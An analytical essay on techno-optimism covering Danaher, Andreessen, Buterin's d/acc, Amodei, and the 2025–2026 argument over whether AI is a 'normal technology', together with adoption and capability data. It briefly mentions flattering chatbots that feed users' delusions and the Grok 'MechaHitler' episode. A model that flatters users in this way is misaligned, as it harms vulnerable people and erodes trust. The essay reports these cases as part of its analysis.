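Nicholas Agar has pressed another objection, that people get used to improvements and become as dissatisfied as before. Danaher replies that this applies mainly to how satisfied people feel. A person who lives to 150 has gained something even if long life has come to seem normal. He adds that some transhumanists, such as David Pearce, hope to raise people's usual level of happiness directly. The reply is convincing about health and survival, but less so about wealth, which many people want partly to feel satisfied.

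Environmentalists object that growth will exhaust the Earth's resources. Optimists answer that industry needs less material for each product. Danaher cites the aluminium drinks can, which weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams in 2011. Each can uses 85% less aluminium, but manufacturers use less in total only if they make fewer than 6.7 times as many cans. Critics point out that the totals often keep rising, above all for carbon emissions. Danaher answers that technology could also support an economy that doesn't grow, and that people have replaced one resource with another before. His answer to the physicists' prediction that the universe will eventually run down is weaker. He mentions a proposal to escape into new parts of the universe but calls it very speculative.

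He accepts the objection that inventions alone are insufficient more readily than any other. He thinks a society needs ways to generate ideas, select the good ones and turn those into things people can use. Markets select profitable ideas, democracies select popular ones, scientists select those that survive testing, and regulators select those that fit the rules. None of them selects directly for what makes life good, so an optimist has to explain why they would choose well, which is close to the critics' own position.

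Danaher takes the charge of irrationality most seriously. Michael Keary, for instance, accused people who model climate policy of assuming that technology will improve smoothly, although past progress came in bursts and owed much to luck. The objection is weaker for individual technologies with long records, whose costs Farmer and Lafond found partly predictable. But Danaher agrees that nobody can predict technology in general more than a few years ahead. He replies that pessimists can't predict it either, and that people can reasonably try to preserve what is already good.

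These concessions rule out strong techno-optimism, which he defines as the view that the good will certainly prevail by a long way and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. Nobody knows enough to justify that certainty, and technology isn't sufficient. He instead defends a modest version, which holds that technology could play a key role in making the good prevail. Whether it does depends partly on the goals people choose together and the institutions they build. If people believe they can succeed, they are more likely to act and therefore to succeed, so he argues that they should cultivate that belief and act on it.

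### From hopeful patients to hopeful societies

To support the causal claim that belief makes success more likely, Danaher relies on studies of individuals. The psychologist Shelley Taylor and her colleagues found that people with HIV or breast cancer tended to do better if they believed they could affect their health. Sandra Murray and her colleagues found something similar among people who idealised their romantic partners. The proposed explanations, such as that hopeful patients suffer less stress and take better care of themselves, are plausible. But patients may also be hopeful because they are less ill.

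Even if hope helps patients, it may not help societies in the same way, because people can sometimes rely on others to contribute to a shared project, while a patient can't rely on other patients to take her pills for her. Suppose 100 households need a flood wall that would be worth £300 to each of them, and the wall needs 60 contributions of £100. A household that cares only about its own money gains by paying only if exactly 59 others will pay. If it is confident that at least 60 others will, it has a reason not to pay, since it can keep its £100 and still be protected by the wall.

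People are often less selfish than that. In a small experiment that Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr reported in 2001, about half the participants gave more to a shared fund if others did. Optimism about what others will do could spread among such people. Danaher also rejects optimism that encourages people to sit back. But his argument then depends on institutions, such as taxes or binding agreements, that make it worthwhile for everyone to contribute.

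The history of public health is more relevant evidence than the morale of patients. In 1966 delegates to the World Health Assembly approved the budget for eradicating smallpox by only two votes, so slightly more pessimism might have stopped the campaign. But the World Health Organization had been at least as confident when it began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, and it abandoned that goal in 1969. These cases suggest that optimism can help people start difficult projects but does not predict whether they will finish them.

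An overoptimistic company or government can also endanger people who never shared its confidence, whereas an overoptimistic patient mainly risks her own disappointment.

*In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism* (Danaher, 2023) applies Danaher's view to transhumanism in reply to Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, who calls himself a "positive pessimist" and thinks utopias lead to tyranny. Danaher agrees that transhumanists should not rely on technology to rescue them, and that imposing a detailed plan for a perfect society is dangerous. He prefers a "horizonal" utopia, which never reaches a final state and whose institutions keep people experimenting. This avoids the tyranny Sorgner fears, but it is less clear who would look after the losers, since Danaher's list of what such a society needs includes creative destruction, in which new firms and products ruin old ones.

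Sand (2024), in *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice*, offers a defence that doesn't depend on forecasts. Theories of justice usually assume scarcity, death and limited altruism. A story about a world without one of these can show which of our ideas about fairness depend on it. If nobody had to die, for example, we might judge an inherited fortune or a job for life very differently. Sand accepts that many such stories are badly motivated and dull, and that readers needn't believe their predictions. The charge of idealisation hardly affects this defence, because a false assumption does no harm in a thought experiment that everyone recognises as one.

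### Andreessen's faith in markets

In the best-known defence of these years, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology has caused. He compares societies to sharks, which "grow or die", and says that "everything good is downstream of growth". He recognises three sources of growth: population, natural resources and technology. He thinks the first two are running out in rich countries, so technology has to provide the rest. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) drew attention to his vision of 50 billion people settling other planets.

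His account of institutions is almost entirely about markets. He names "regulatory capture", in which established firms use the rules to keep out rivals, among the enemies of progress. He also writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder. Nordmann described this accusation in 2007 but could not name anyone who had made it in full. This version has the same gap, since it assumes that the AI would have worked and reached those people in time.

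Andreessen defends the assumption that technology's benefits are shared by arguing that markets spread them through lower prices and higher wages. Shin (2023) quotes a June 2023 essay in which he argued that manufacturers want the largest possible market, so they cut prices until everyone on the planet can afford the product. His examples include cars, radio, electricity and mobile phones.

Mobile phones are a good example, because private firms took them to billions of poor people within about thirty years. Electricity is a worse example, because power companies could not recover the cost of running lines to scattered farmhouses. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten American city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did. Most farms were connected only after the federal government began lending to rural cooperatives. Around 700 million people still have no electricity, more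 than 140 years after the first public power stations opened.

Andreessen's main evidence on prices is the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic", since society gets about fifty times as much as the inventor.

### What Nordhaus measured

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated how much extra profit American firms earned by innovating. He named these profits after Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who described how innovators earn high returns until imitators catch up. The alchemist of the title expects to get rich by turning lead into gold, but forgets that plentiful gold would be cheap.

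Nordhaus could not observe the value of every invention, so he compared profits with productivity across the economy. If innovators kept most of the value they created, profits should have risen sharply whenever productivity did. In the figures for 1948 to 2001, profits rose only slightly when productivity rose. In an earlier version of the paper, he estimated that innovators at first capture about 7% of the savings from an innovation, and that this share shrinks by about a fifth each year as competitors copy them.

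An invention might save the economy £100 every year and earn its inventor £7 in the first year, then a fifth less each year after that. After sixteen years, the inventor would have collected about £34 of the £1,600 saved, or 2.1%. This calculation ignores that money now is worth more than money later, but it shows how a small initial share that shrinks quickly can produce a figure close to Nordhaus's estimate of 2.2%.

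Nordhaus's result is strong evidence against the idea that innovators usually keep most of the gains, but it doesn't show how the other 98% is divided. If a new process makes air travel 10% cheaper, a family that spends £10,000 a year on flights saves £1,000, and one that spends £100 saves £10. A person who never flies saves nothing, and may live under a flight path and have to put up with the noise. Nordhaus didn't subtract the harm from noise or pollution, or the losses of workers whose skills new inventions made obsolete. His figure is also an average for the whole economy up to 2001, so a particular company may keep a much larger share, especially if it has no close competitors.

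Andreessen thus infers from the fact that inventors get little that people in general get a lot. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) partly addressed the gap in this argument in a podcast about the manifesto, where they discussed how technology could support marginalised communities.

### When higher productivity raises wages

Andreessen argues that markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity, the amount that one more worker adds to output. He concludes that technology raises wages because it makes workers more productive, and he says three hundred years of history prove it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson had disputed this link between productivity and wages in *Power and Progress*, published a few months before the manifesto. They call it the "productivity bandwagon" and argue that it works only under two conditions.

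One condition is that the technology must increase what an additional worker adds to output. A machine can raise average output without doing this. Suppose ten weavers each make 10 yards of cloth a day, and their employer buys a machine that makes 300 yards a day and takes two people to run. Output per worker rises from 10 yards to 150, but a third operator would add nothing, so the employer has no reason to hire one. To employ all ten weavers at the new rate, the firm would have to buy more machines and sell 1,500 yards a day, fifteen times as much as before. New tasks, such as repairing and designing the machines, can also raise the demand for workers.

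The other condition is that employers share the gains. They may do so because they compete for workers, because workers have joined a union, or because the law requires it. If workers have few alternatives and no right to organise, their employer can keep most of the value they add.

Acemoglu and Johnson use early industrial Britain as one of their main examples. The economic historian Robert Allen has estimated how far wages lagged behind production.

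| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Over the whole 120 years, output per worker rose by about 177% and wages by about 150%, so Andreessen is nearly right about the long run. But someone who began work in 1780 was unlikely to live to see those gains. The first textile machines replaced skilled spinners and weavers, and mill owners hired many women and children at low pay. Trade unions were illegal until 1824. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that conditions improved for workers after about 1840 because railways and engineering created many new kinds of work, and because unions, factory laws and a wider right to vote gave workers more power.

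British mills used more than fifty times as much raw cotton in 1840 as in 1780, so a lack of demand for cloth doesn't explain why wages weren't higher. This favours the bargaining-power part of the explanation. But the British population roughly doubled in the same period, and wars with France and taxes on imported grain made food expensive. These would have held real wages down even under better labour laws, and without the machines wages might have fallen. Historians also disagree about how fast wages grew, with Gregory Clark's estimates showing faster growth than Allen's.

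The British case therefore can't show how much of the delay was due to weak institutions, but it is enough to refute the claim that higher productivity raises wages promptly and by itself. Acemoglu and Johnson think governments, firms and workers can steer technology towards creating new tasks, so they aren't pessimists about it. In Danaher's terms, they accept the hope but think the technology premise depends on who has power.

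### How technology executives write

The 2025 preprint *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* allows a comparison between Andreessen and others who fund or build AI. It covers 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two by each of seven executives and investors. It classifies sentences, for example as a promise of utopia or an acknowledgement of risk, and weights them differently. Each text's score is its total for sentences that express excessive trust in technology minus its total for sentences that challenge it.

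The scores vary widely. Andreessen's two texts are extreme examples of one-sided enthusiasm, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy are strongly critical of such trust in technology. Ten of the 14 texts combine a promise of utopia with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Thirteen acknowledge some risk, then manage or justify it in a way that favours technology, while Andreessen's manifesto acknowledges no concerns.

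Five of the seven writers became more enthusiastic between their two texts, which the preprint links to competition, investment and politics after the launch of ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of a trend, because five or more of the seven would become more enthusiastic about 23% of the time if each were equally likely to move in either direction. An essay for the public will also differ from a speech on regulation, as noted in the preprint.

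Another problem with the scoring is that it counts every proposal to solve a problem with technology as evidence of excessive trust. An executive who recommends better software to fix a software fault gets a higher score, although that may be the right remedy. This casts more doubt on the claim that executives mention risks only as a preamble than on the finding that they differ greatly.

The preprint puts Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* in a separate category, "Benign Techno-Optimism", for texts that promise a great deal but also say that people and institutions must steer technology. It also raises the suspicion that such moderation may protect the industry from stricter outside control. That is possible, but the text alone can't settle it, since sincere and strategic writers might use the same words. Their response to safety rules that would cost them money is better evidence.

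### Buterin's preference for defence

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, about a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees that technology has brought huge benefits and that delay has costs. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that firms seeking profit won't automatically choose a good direction. He also regards AI as different from earlier inventions because it could replace humans as the most capable beings on Earth.

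Buterin's programme, d/acc, is to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help anyone attack. The "d" stands for defence, and also for decentralisation and democracy. The programme is a version of Bostrom's differential technological development with an added political aim. Buterin fears a dictator almost as much as a catastrophe, so he wants protection that doesn't require anyone to control everybody else. He points out that Switzerland's mountains helped it stay independent by making it hard to invade.

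Clean indoor air is one of his best examples. Suppose each person with a new virus infects two others. One case then leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If filters and ultraviolet lamps prevent 60% of infections, each person infects only 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. The lamps work without identifying who released the virus, whereas Bostrom's surveillance scheme depends on watching everyone.

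Andreessen uses Nordhaus's estimate to show how much innovation benefits others, but it also helps explain why a market might provide too few useful inventions. Suppose a better air filter would cost £5 million to develop and be worth £100 million to society. An innovator who could keep only 2% of that value would earn £2 million and lose £3 million overall. Buterin wants donors and public funds to pay for some of these inventions.

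In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin gave institutions a larger role. He suggested making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. For example, large AI chips could be built to stop working unless several international bodies approved them each week. The approval would cover all such chips or none, so that nobody could use it to switch off a single rival.

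Letting a few bodies switch off most of the world's AI is hard to combine with decentralisation. They would have great power, even if they could use it only in one way. States would also have to trust the chips' manufacturers and agree not to build chips of their own. Buterin accepts these drawbacks only for an emergency, but the bodies would have to exist before the emergency began.

It is also often unclear whether a technology favours defence. A program that finds software flaws helps a hospital to repair its systems and a criminal to break into them. The criminal needs only one unrepaired flaw, so the result depends on how quickly the hospital installs updates, and therefore on its budget and staff. Defences might also fail against a machine far more intelligent than people. Buterin therefore hopes that humans will eventually join their minds to computers. This is a return to transhumanism,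 and Jones's doubts about whether brains can be connected or copied in that way apply to it.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what might happen if everything went well. He imagines an AI that is more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and runs in millions of copies, like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects the idea that it would transform the world in days, and lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

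- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and mice grow no faster for a cleverer scientist.
- Researchers may lack the data to answer a question.
- Some systems, such as a national economy, are too complex or chaotic to predict well.
- People impose constraints through laws, rules for clinical trials and habits.
- The laws of physics can't be broken.

Amodei's list of obstacles includes society, which answers much of the charge that optimists assume separate effects. But he expects intelligence to find ways around most of these obstacles over time. An AI might design experiments that need less data, for instance. Limits that people impose are an exception, because he says a well-behaved AI would not want to break laws or harm anyone to get past them. Voters, officials and companies would have to change those limits themselves.

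His central forecast is that, once such AI exists, biologists will make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that much of biology depends on a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, that make many others possible. A few talented researchers make most of them, so a vast supply of talent could bring them much sooner.

As with Kurzweil's forecast, slow clinical trials limit the gain from faster thinking. Research could become ten times as fast only if the experiments and trials that AI can't shorten currently take up no more than 10% of the time. But AI could also make each trial more useful. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, although no single drug would arrive sooner. Running twice as many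 trials would then produce ten times as many drugs. The forecast is therefore possible, but even in this favourable calculation, part of the increase depends on institutions providing patients, doctors and money for the extra trials.

Danaher's template shows where the rest of the essay is strong and where it is weak.

| Premise | Amodei's version | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Medicine advances tenfold faster, and poor countries grow very quickly | Growth in poor countries |
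| Values | Health, freedom from poverty, peace, democracy and meaningful work | How to rank them if they conflict |
| Evaluation | The good prevails by a large margin | Whether most people share in the gains |
| Technology | AI is the main cause of progress in medicine, and one cause among several elsewhere | Peace and democracy |

Amodei's list of values is so broad that few people would reject all of it, as Danaher recommends. His factual claims are less secure. He thinks the human lifespan might double to 150 years, and notes that this would match the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75. He admits that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, while the next would require slowing ageing. Even if no American child died before the age of five, US life expectancy would rise by only about half a year. The earlier gain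 therefore gives no reason to expect another of the same size.

He is less confident about poverty than about medicine. As a hopeful scenario, he suggests that poor countries' economies might grow by 20% a year, which could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person within a decade. At that rate, an economy grows 6.2-fold in ten years. If the population also grows by 2.5% a year, income per person rises only 4.8-fold, from about $2,000 to $9,700, which would still be an extraordinary improvement. China, the usual example of rapid development, grew by about 10% a year for three decades and needed roads, schools and a functioning state to do so.

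The technology premise is weakest in politics. Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace, because dictators can use it for propaganda and surveillance. He wants democracies to keep a lead in AI and share its benefits with countries that join them. He is hoping governments will choose this, and his own company is competing in the race that makes restraint difficult. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down.

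In Danaher's terms, he is a moderate optimist about medicine, where he thinks success is likely, and a weak optimist about politics, where he thinks it is possible. The evaluation premise depends on both medicine and politics, because a treatment benefits only the people who get it. Scientists developed effective Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year, yet at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received at least one dose.

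## Fast capability and slow adoption: the dispute over AI as a normal technology, 2025–2026

Amodei expected intelligence to find ways around most of the obstacles that delay AI's benefits. Two forecasts published in April 2025 disagree about how long this would take. The AI Futures Project, a Californian research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI transforms the world before the end of the decade. Two weeks later Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects on the economy to take decades.

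They think a "normal" technology can still have large and unpredictable effects. That September, in a guide on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots can feed had surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen. They reject technological determinism because such effects come from people and technology acting on each other, much as Allenby and Sarewitz argued about air travel. They found the account of technology in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026 "eerily accurate", but his predictions about society were mostly wrong about the direction of change, as he later conceded. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, though Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 also did badly on products that people had to adopt.

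### Four stages between the laboratory and society

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt an older theory of how innovations spread and separate four stages, each with its own speed limits. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrated the stages with software.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A language model that can write code | Costly experiments, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
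| Application | A code editor that contains the model | Making the product reliable |
| Adoption | Individuals create simple apps with it | Learning what it does well and badly |
| Diffusion | Software that fits each user becomes ordinary | Changing organisations, laws and professions |

Fast progress at one stage doesn't remove the limits at the others. American air traffic controllers still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology. Everyone involved knows how much this costs, but they lack the money to replace it and haven't agreed on how to do so, and more capable computers wouldn't solve either problem. Safety concerns cause further delay where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. A newer tool for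 detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, but missed two-thirds of the cases when hospitals used it.

They also distinguish deployment, which makes a feature available, from diffusion, which changes what people do. OpenAI can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight. But according to the newsletter, almost a year after models that reason step by step reached ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that figure for free accounts and 7% for Plus subscribers. In August 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model for each question, and within days use rose to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers. The episode supports the claim that users learn slowly, but it also shows that a company can sometimes redesign a product so that users have less to learn.

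### How factories took up electricity

The comparison with electricity relies on a well-documented case. The economic historian Paul David published *The Dynamo and the Computer* in 1990, when companies had been buying computers for years with little visible effect on productivity. He pointed out that electricity had once been just as disappointing. Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and didn't supply half until about 1920.

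A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Engineers put the machines close to the shaft and stacked workshops on several floors. The whole system had to turn even if only one machine was in use. The first factories to electrify just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then build lighter factories on a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and switch off those they didn't need.

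Suppose power makes up 3% of a factory's costs and wages make up 40%. Even free electricity would cut costs by only 3%. But if a new layout lets the same workers make a third more goods, the wages in each item fall by a quarter and its total cost falls by about 10%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reorganisation rather than the motor. The reorganisation took decades because architects and engineers had to learn the new methods, and owners whose old factories still worked had little reason to pull them down. David calculated that the spread of these smaller motors could explain about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. This is a statistical association, and factory owners changed other things in the same years. But computers followed a similar course after he wrote, when American productivity growth roughly doubled for about a decade from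 1995.

Electricity might have spread unusually slowly. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over about two centuries. The average lag after invention was 45 years, but it shrank by about four years for each decade later that a technology was invented. If that trend continued linearly, a lag of 45 years would fall to about five within a century. These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there will be a lag, but give little reason to expect AI's to be as long as electricity's.

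In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in how soon technologies arrived but widened in how intensively people used them.

### The case that AI will do its own adapting

*AI 2027* describes a technology whose progress hardly depends on people reorganising. In 2027 a fictional American company uses its AI systems to do AI research, producing better systems that do the research faster still. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), the scenario includes AI agents that outperform humans at virtually every task within two years, and an arms race between the United States and China.

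*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the average ones. Sepsis software spread slowly because a hospital had to buy it, install it and train its staff. A chatbot is so general that a doctor can consult it as she would a colleague, without asking permission. Some companies are also far less careful than hospitals. In July 2025 xAI released an untested update of its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler", and millions of people continued to ask it factual questions.

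The argument is strong where early adopters can take customers from slower firms. Suppose 5 of 100 equally large firms adopt AI and grow by 50% a year while the others do not grow. The adopters produce 5% of the industry's output at first, 29% after five years and 75% after ten. A survey in the first year would record 5% adoption, which would not indicate how large the adopters' share would become. The argument is weaker for hospitals, which cannot grow at that rate without new buildings, nurses and licences.

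The two groups disagree even about how many people use AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. Both figures could be right, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes in a treatment plan is using it for a clinical decision but not for a diagnosis.

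Kokotajlo's group also think most adopters don't matter much. Their scenario depends mainly on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. No regulator stops a laboratory from using its newest model the day it is ready, and the laboratory's staff already know how to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap, since Dafoe's argument about competition applies most strongly to armies.

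The most important part of the reply is that sufficiently capable AI could remove the obstacles itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI system might redesign an office, write the training manual and help officials simplify the rules. Kokotajlo's group are equally doubtful about limits on how fast AI can learn from the world. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of cautious testing, while some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. The group conclude that the delay came from how inefficiently today's AI learns, which engineers may improve. The comparison leaves out the sixteen or so years teenagers spend learning to see and move before they drive. But an AI model can also learn a great deal before it drives, so this omission doesn't show that there is a fixed limit on how fast AI can learn.

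David's history suggests which obstacles such a system could remove. It could have supplied the new factory plans at once, saving owners years of waiting for architects to learn, but demolishing a sound building would still have been unprofitable. Adopting software doesn't require demolishing a factory, but companies have contracts, and professionals have licences they want to keep. Better advice might persuade people to give these up sooner, though some would be right to refuse.

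Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they spend little time on the possibility of AI learning to improve its own design because external obstacles would remain even then. But in a footnote to their guide, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. Self-improvement therefore matters more to their argument than the main text suggests.

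### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025, members of both teams published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal at all if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

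Much of the dispute is therefore about whether strong AGI will arrive soon. Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They doubt that a laboratory can build strong AGI just by enlarging its models. They think developers will need long experience with AI in real-world use, so slow adoption would also hold back invention.

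The statement in Asterisk includes several shared predictions, and events have already tested some of them. Both sides thought AI might reach expert level on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expected AI to be unable to work alone for long periods before strong AGI, and to still not be independently discovering new science in early 2029.

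The expectation about agents working alone looks doubtful. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Writing in *AI as Normal Technology*, they noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. They still counted it among "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

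The expectation about science also looks doubtful, at least in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Both sides had expected this progress to take longer. But mathematical research needs no patients or laboratory animals, so it is a poor guide to how fast AI will advance medicine.

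### Capability and adoption side by side

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR published many of these estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026 and newer ones in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions, all of which people can solve. The foundation published the latest results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026.

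The best official measure of adoption in the United States is a Census Bureau survey of firms' AI use. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed its figures in August 2026. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published the same month, the consultancy McKinsey reports what companies say about their use of AI and its effect on profit. Revenue shows what customers will pay. Sherwood News took OpenAI's revenue figure for 2025 from the company's finance chief. The figure for September 2026 is less certain because Axios took it from unnamed sources.

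| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 3 hours 34 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) | METR |
| Best ARC-AGI-3 score | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | ARC Prize |
| US firms using AI | 18% | 22%, eight months later | Minneapolis Fed, Tabarrok |
| Firms with over $1 billion in revenue that are scaling up AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) | McKinsey |
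| Firms reporting any effect on profit | 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) | McKinsey |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Over $20 billion (2025) | About $70 billion (September 2026) | Sherwood News, Axios |

Capability has clearly risen faster than the share of firms using AI. But the measures have different units, and several have serious limits.

METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software problems, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. In January it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but a correction in March cut recent models' measurements by up to 20%, and later estimates by others are nearer four months. A 50% success rate is also more useful in jobs where the work is quick to check. Suppose a model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours, so that it needs two attempts on average. If someone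 can check each attempt in ten minutes, the model saves most of those five hours. If each check takes three hours, the two checks take longer than doing the task.

The ARC-AGI-3 result depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup the foundation uses to compare models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with tools OpenAI had designed to manage its memory. The difference supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a model and an application, but it also suggests that developers can sometimes finish the application stage very quickly.

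In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests, so this doesn't quite refute the prediction, but it makes the idea that AI can't persuade much better than humans much harder to believe.

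The Census adoption figure gives the same weight to a firm that uses AI to draft an occasional email as to one that has reorganised around it. If the share of firms using AI kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, it would reach 50% in the spring of 2031, or about two years earlier if it kept rising by the same proportion. Electric motors took roughly two decades to go from 5% to 50% of factory power. AI may therefore be reaching firms faster than electricity did, even though its adoption looks slow beside its test scores. But using AI at all is a much lower standard than getting half a factory's power from electric motors.

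Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. ChatGPT reached about 100 million users in two months, and Altman put its weekly users at 800 million in October 2025. But user counts don't show how much people use it. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The researchers estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that workers saved a quarter of the time they spent using it. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could take a national tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session.

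Revenue is the adoption measure that best supports a forecast of rapid change. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. If this and the reports about OpenAI are right, the two companies' combined revenue is only about 0.1 per cent of world output, but OpenAI's has more than tripled in under a year. If their combined revenue tripled every year for four more years, it would reach around a tenth of today's world output, so either growth will slow sharply or the economy will soon look very different. Revenue reflects what customers hope to gain, and some of it comes from experiments they may abandon.

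McKinsey's unchanged 37% seems to support the slow forecast, because more large firms are scaling up agents without more firms seeing any effect on profit. Factories that had bought a motor but kept their belts might have given similar answers. But AI can also bring real benefits that don't show up in profit. If every law firm uses AI to work faster and competition cuts their fees, clients gain while the firms' profits stay the same. Narayanan and Kapoor fear a worse outcome, in which lawyers on both sides use the saved time to produce more documents for each other to read. That would repeat the race between Ann and Ben, with AI in place of the height treatment.

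According to a September 2026 article by MIT Sloan, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the upper estimate, programmers did more than twice as much coding for each release. Testing, approval and deciding what to build may be limiting releases. The extra code could also have made each release better, and companies write a lot of software that is never downloaded. But if users' attention is the limit, writing code faster will not help much.

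Effects on jobs have been uneven, and change that is slow across the whole economy can still be fast for people starting their careers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

AI laboratories provide the best test of the claim that the boldest users matter most, because few things delay adoption there. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise this work and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Adoption inside a laboratory can therefore take months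 rather than decades.

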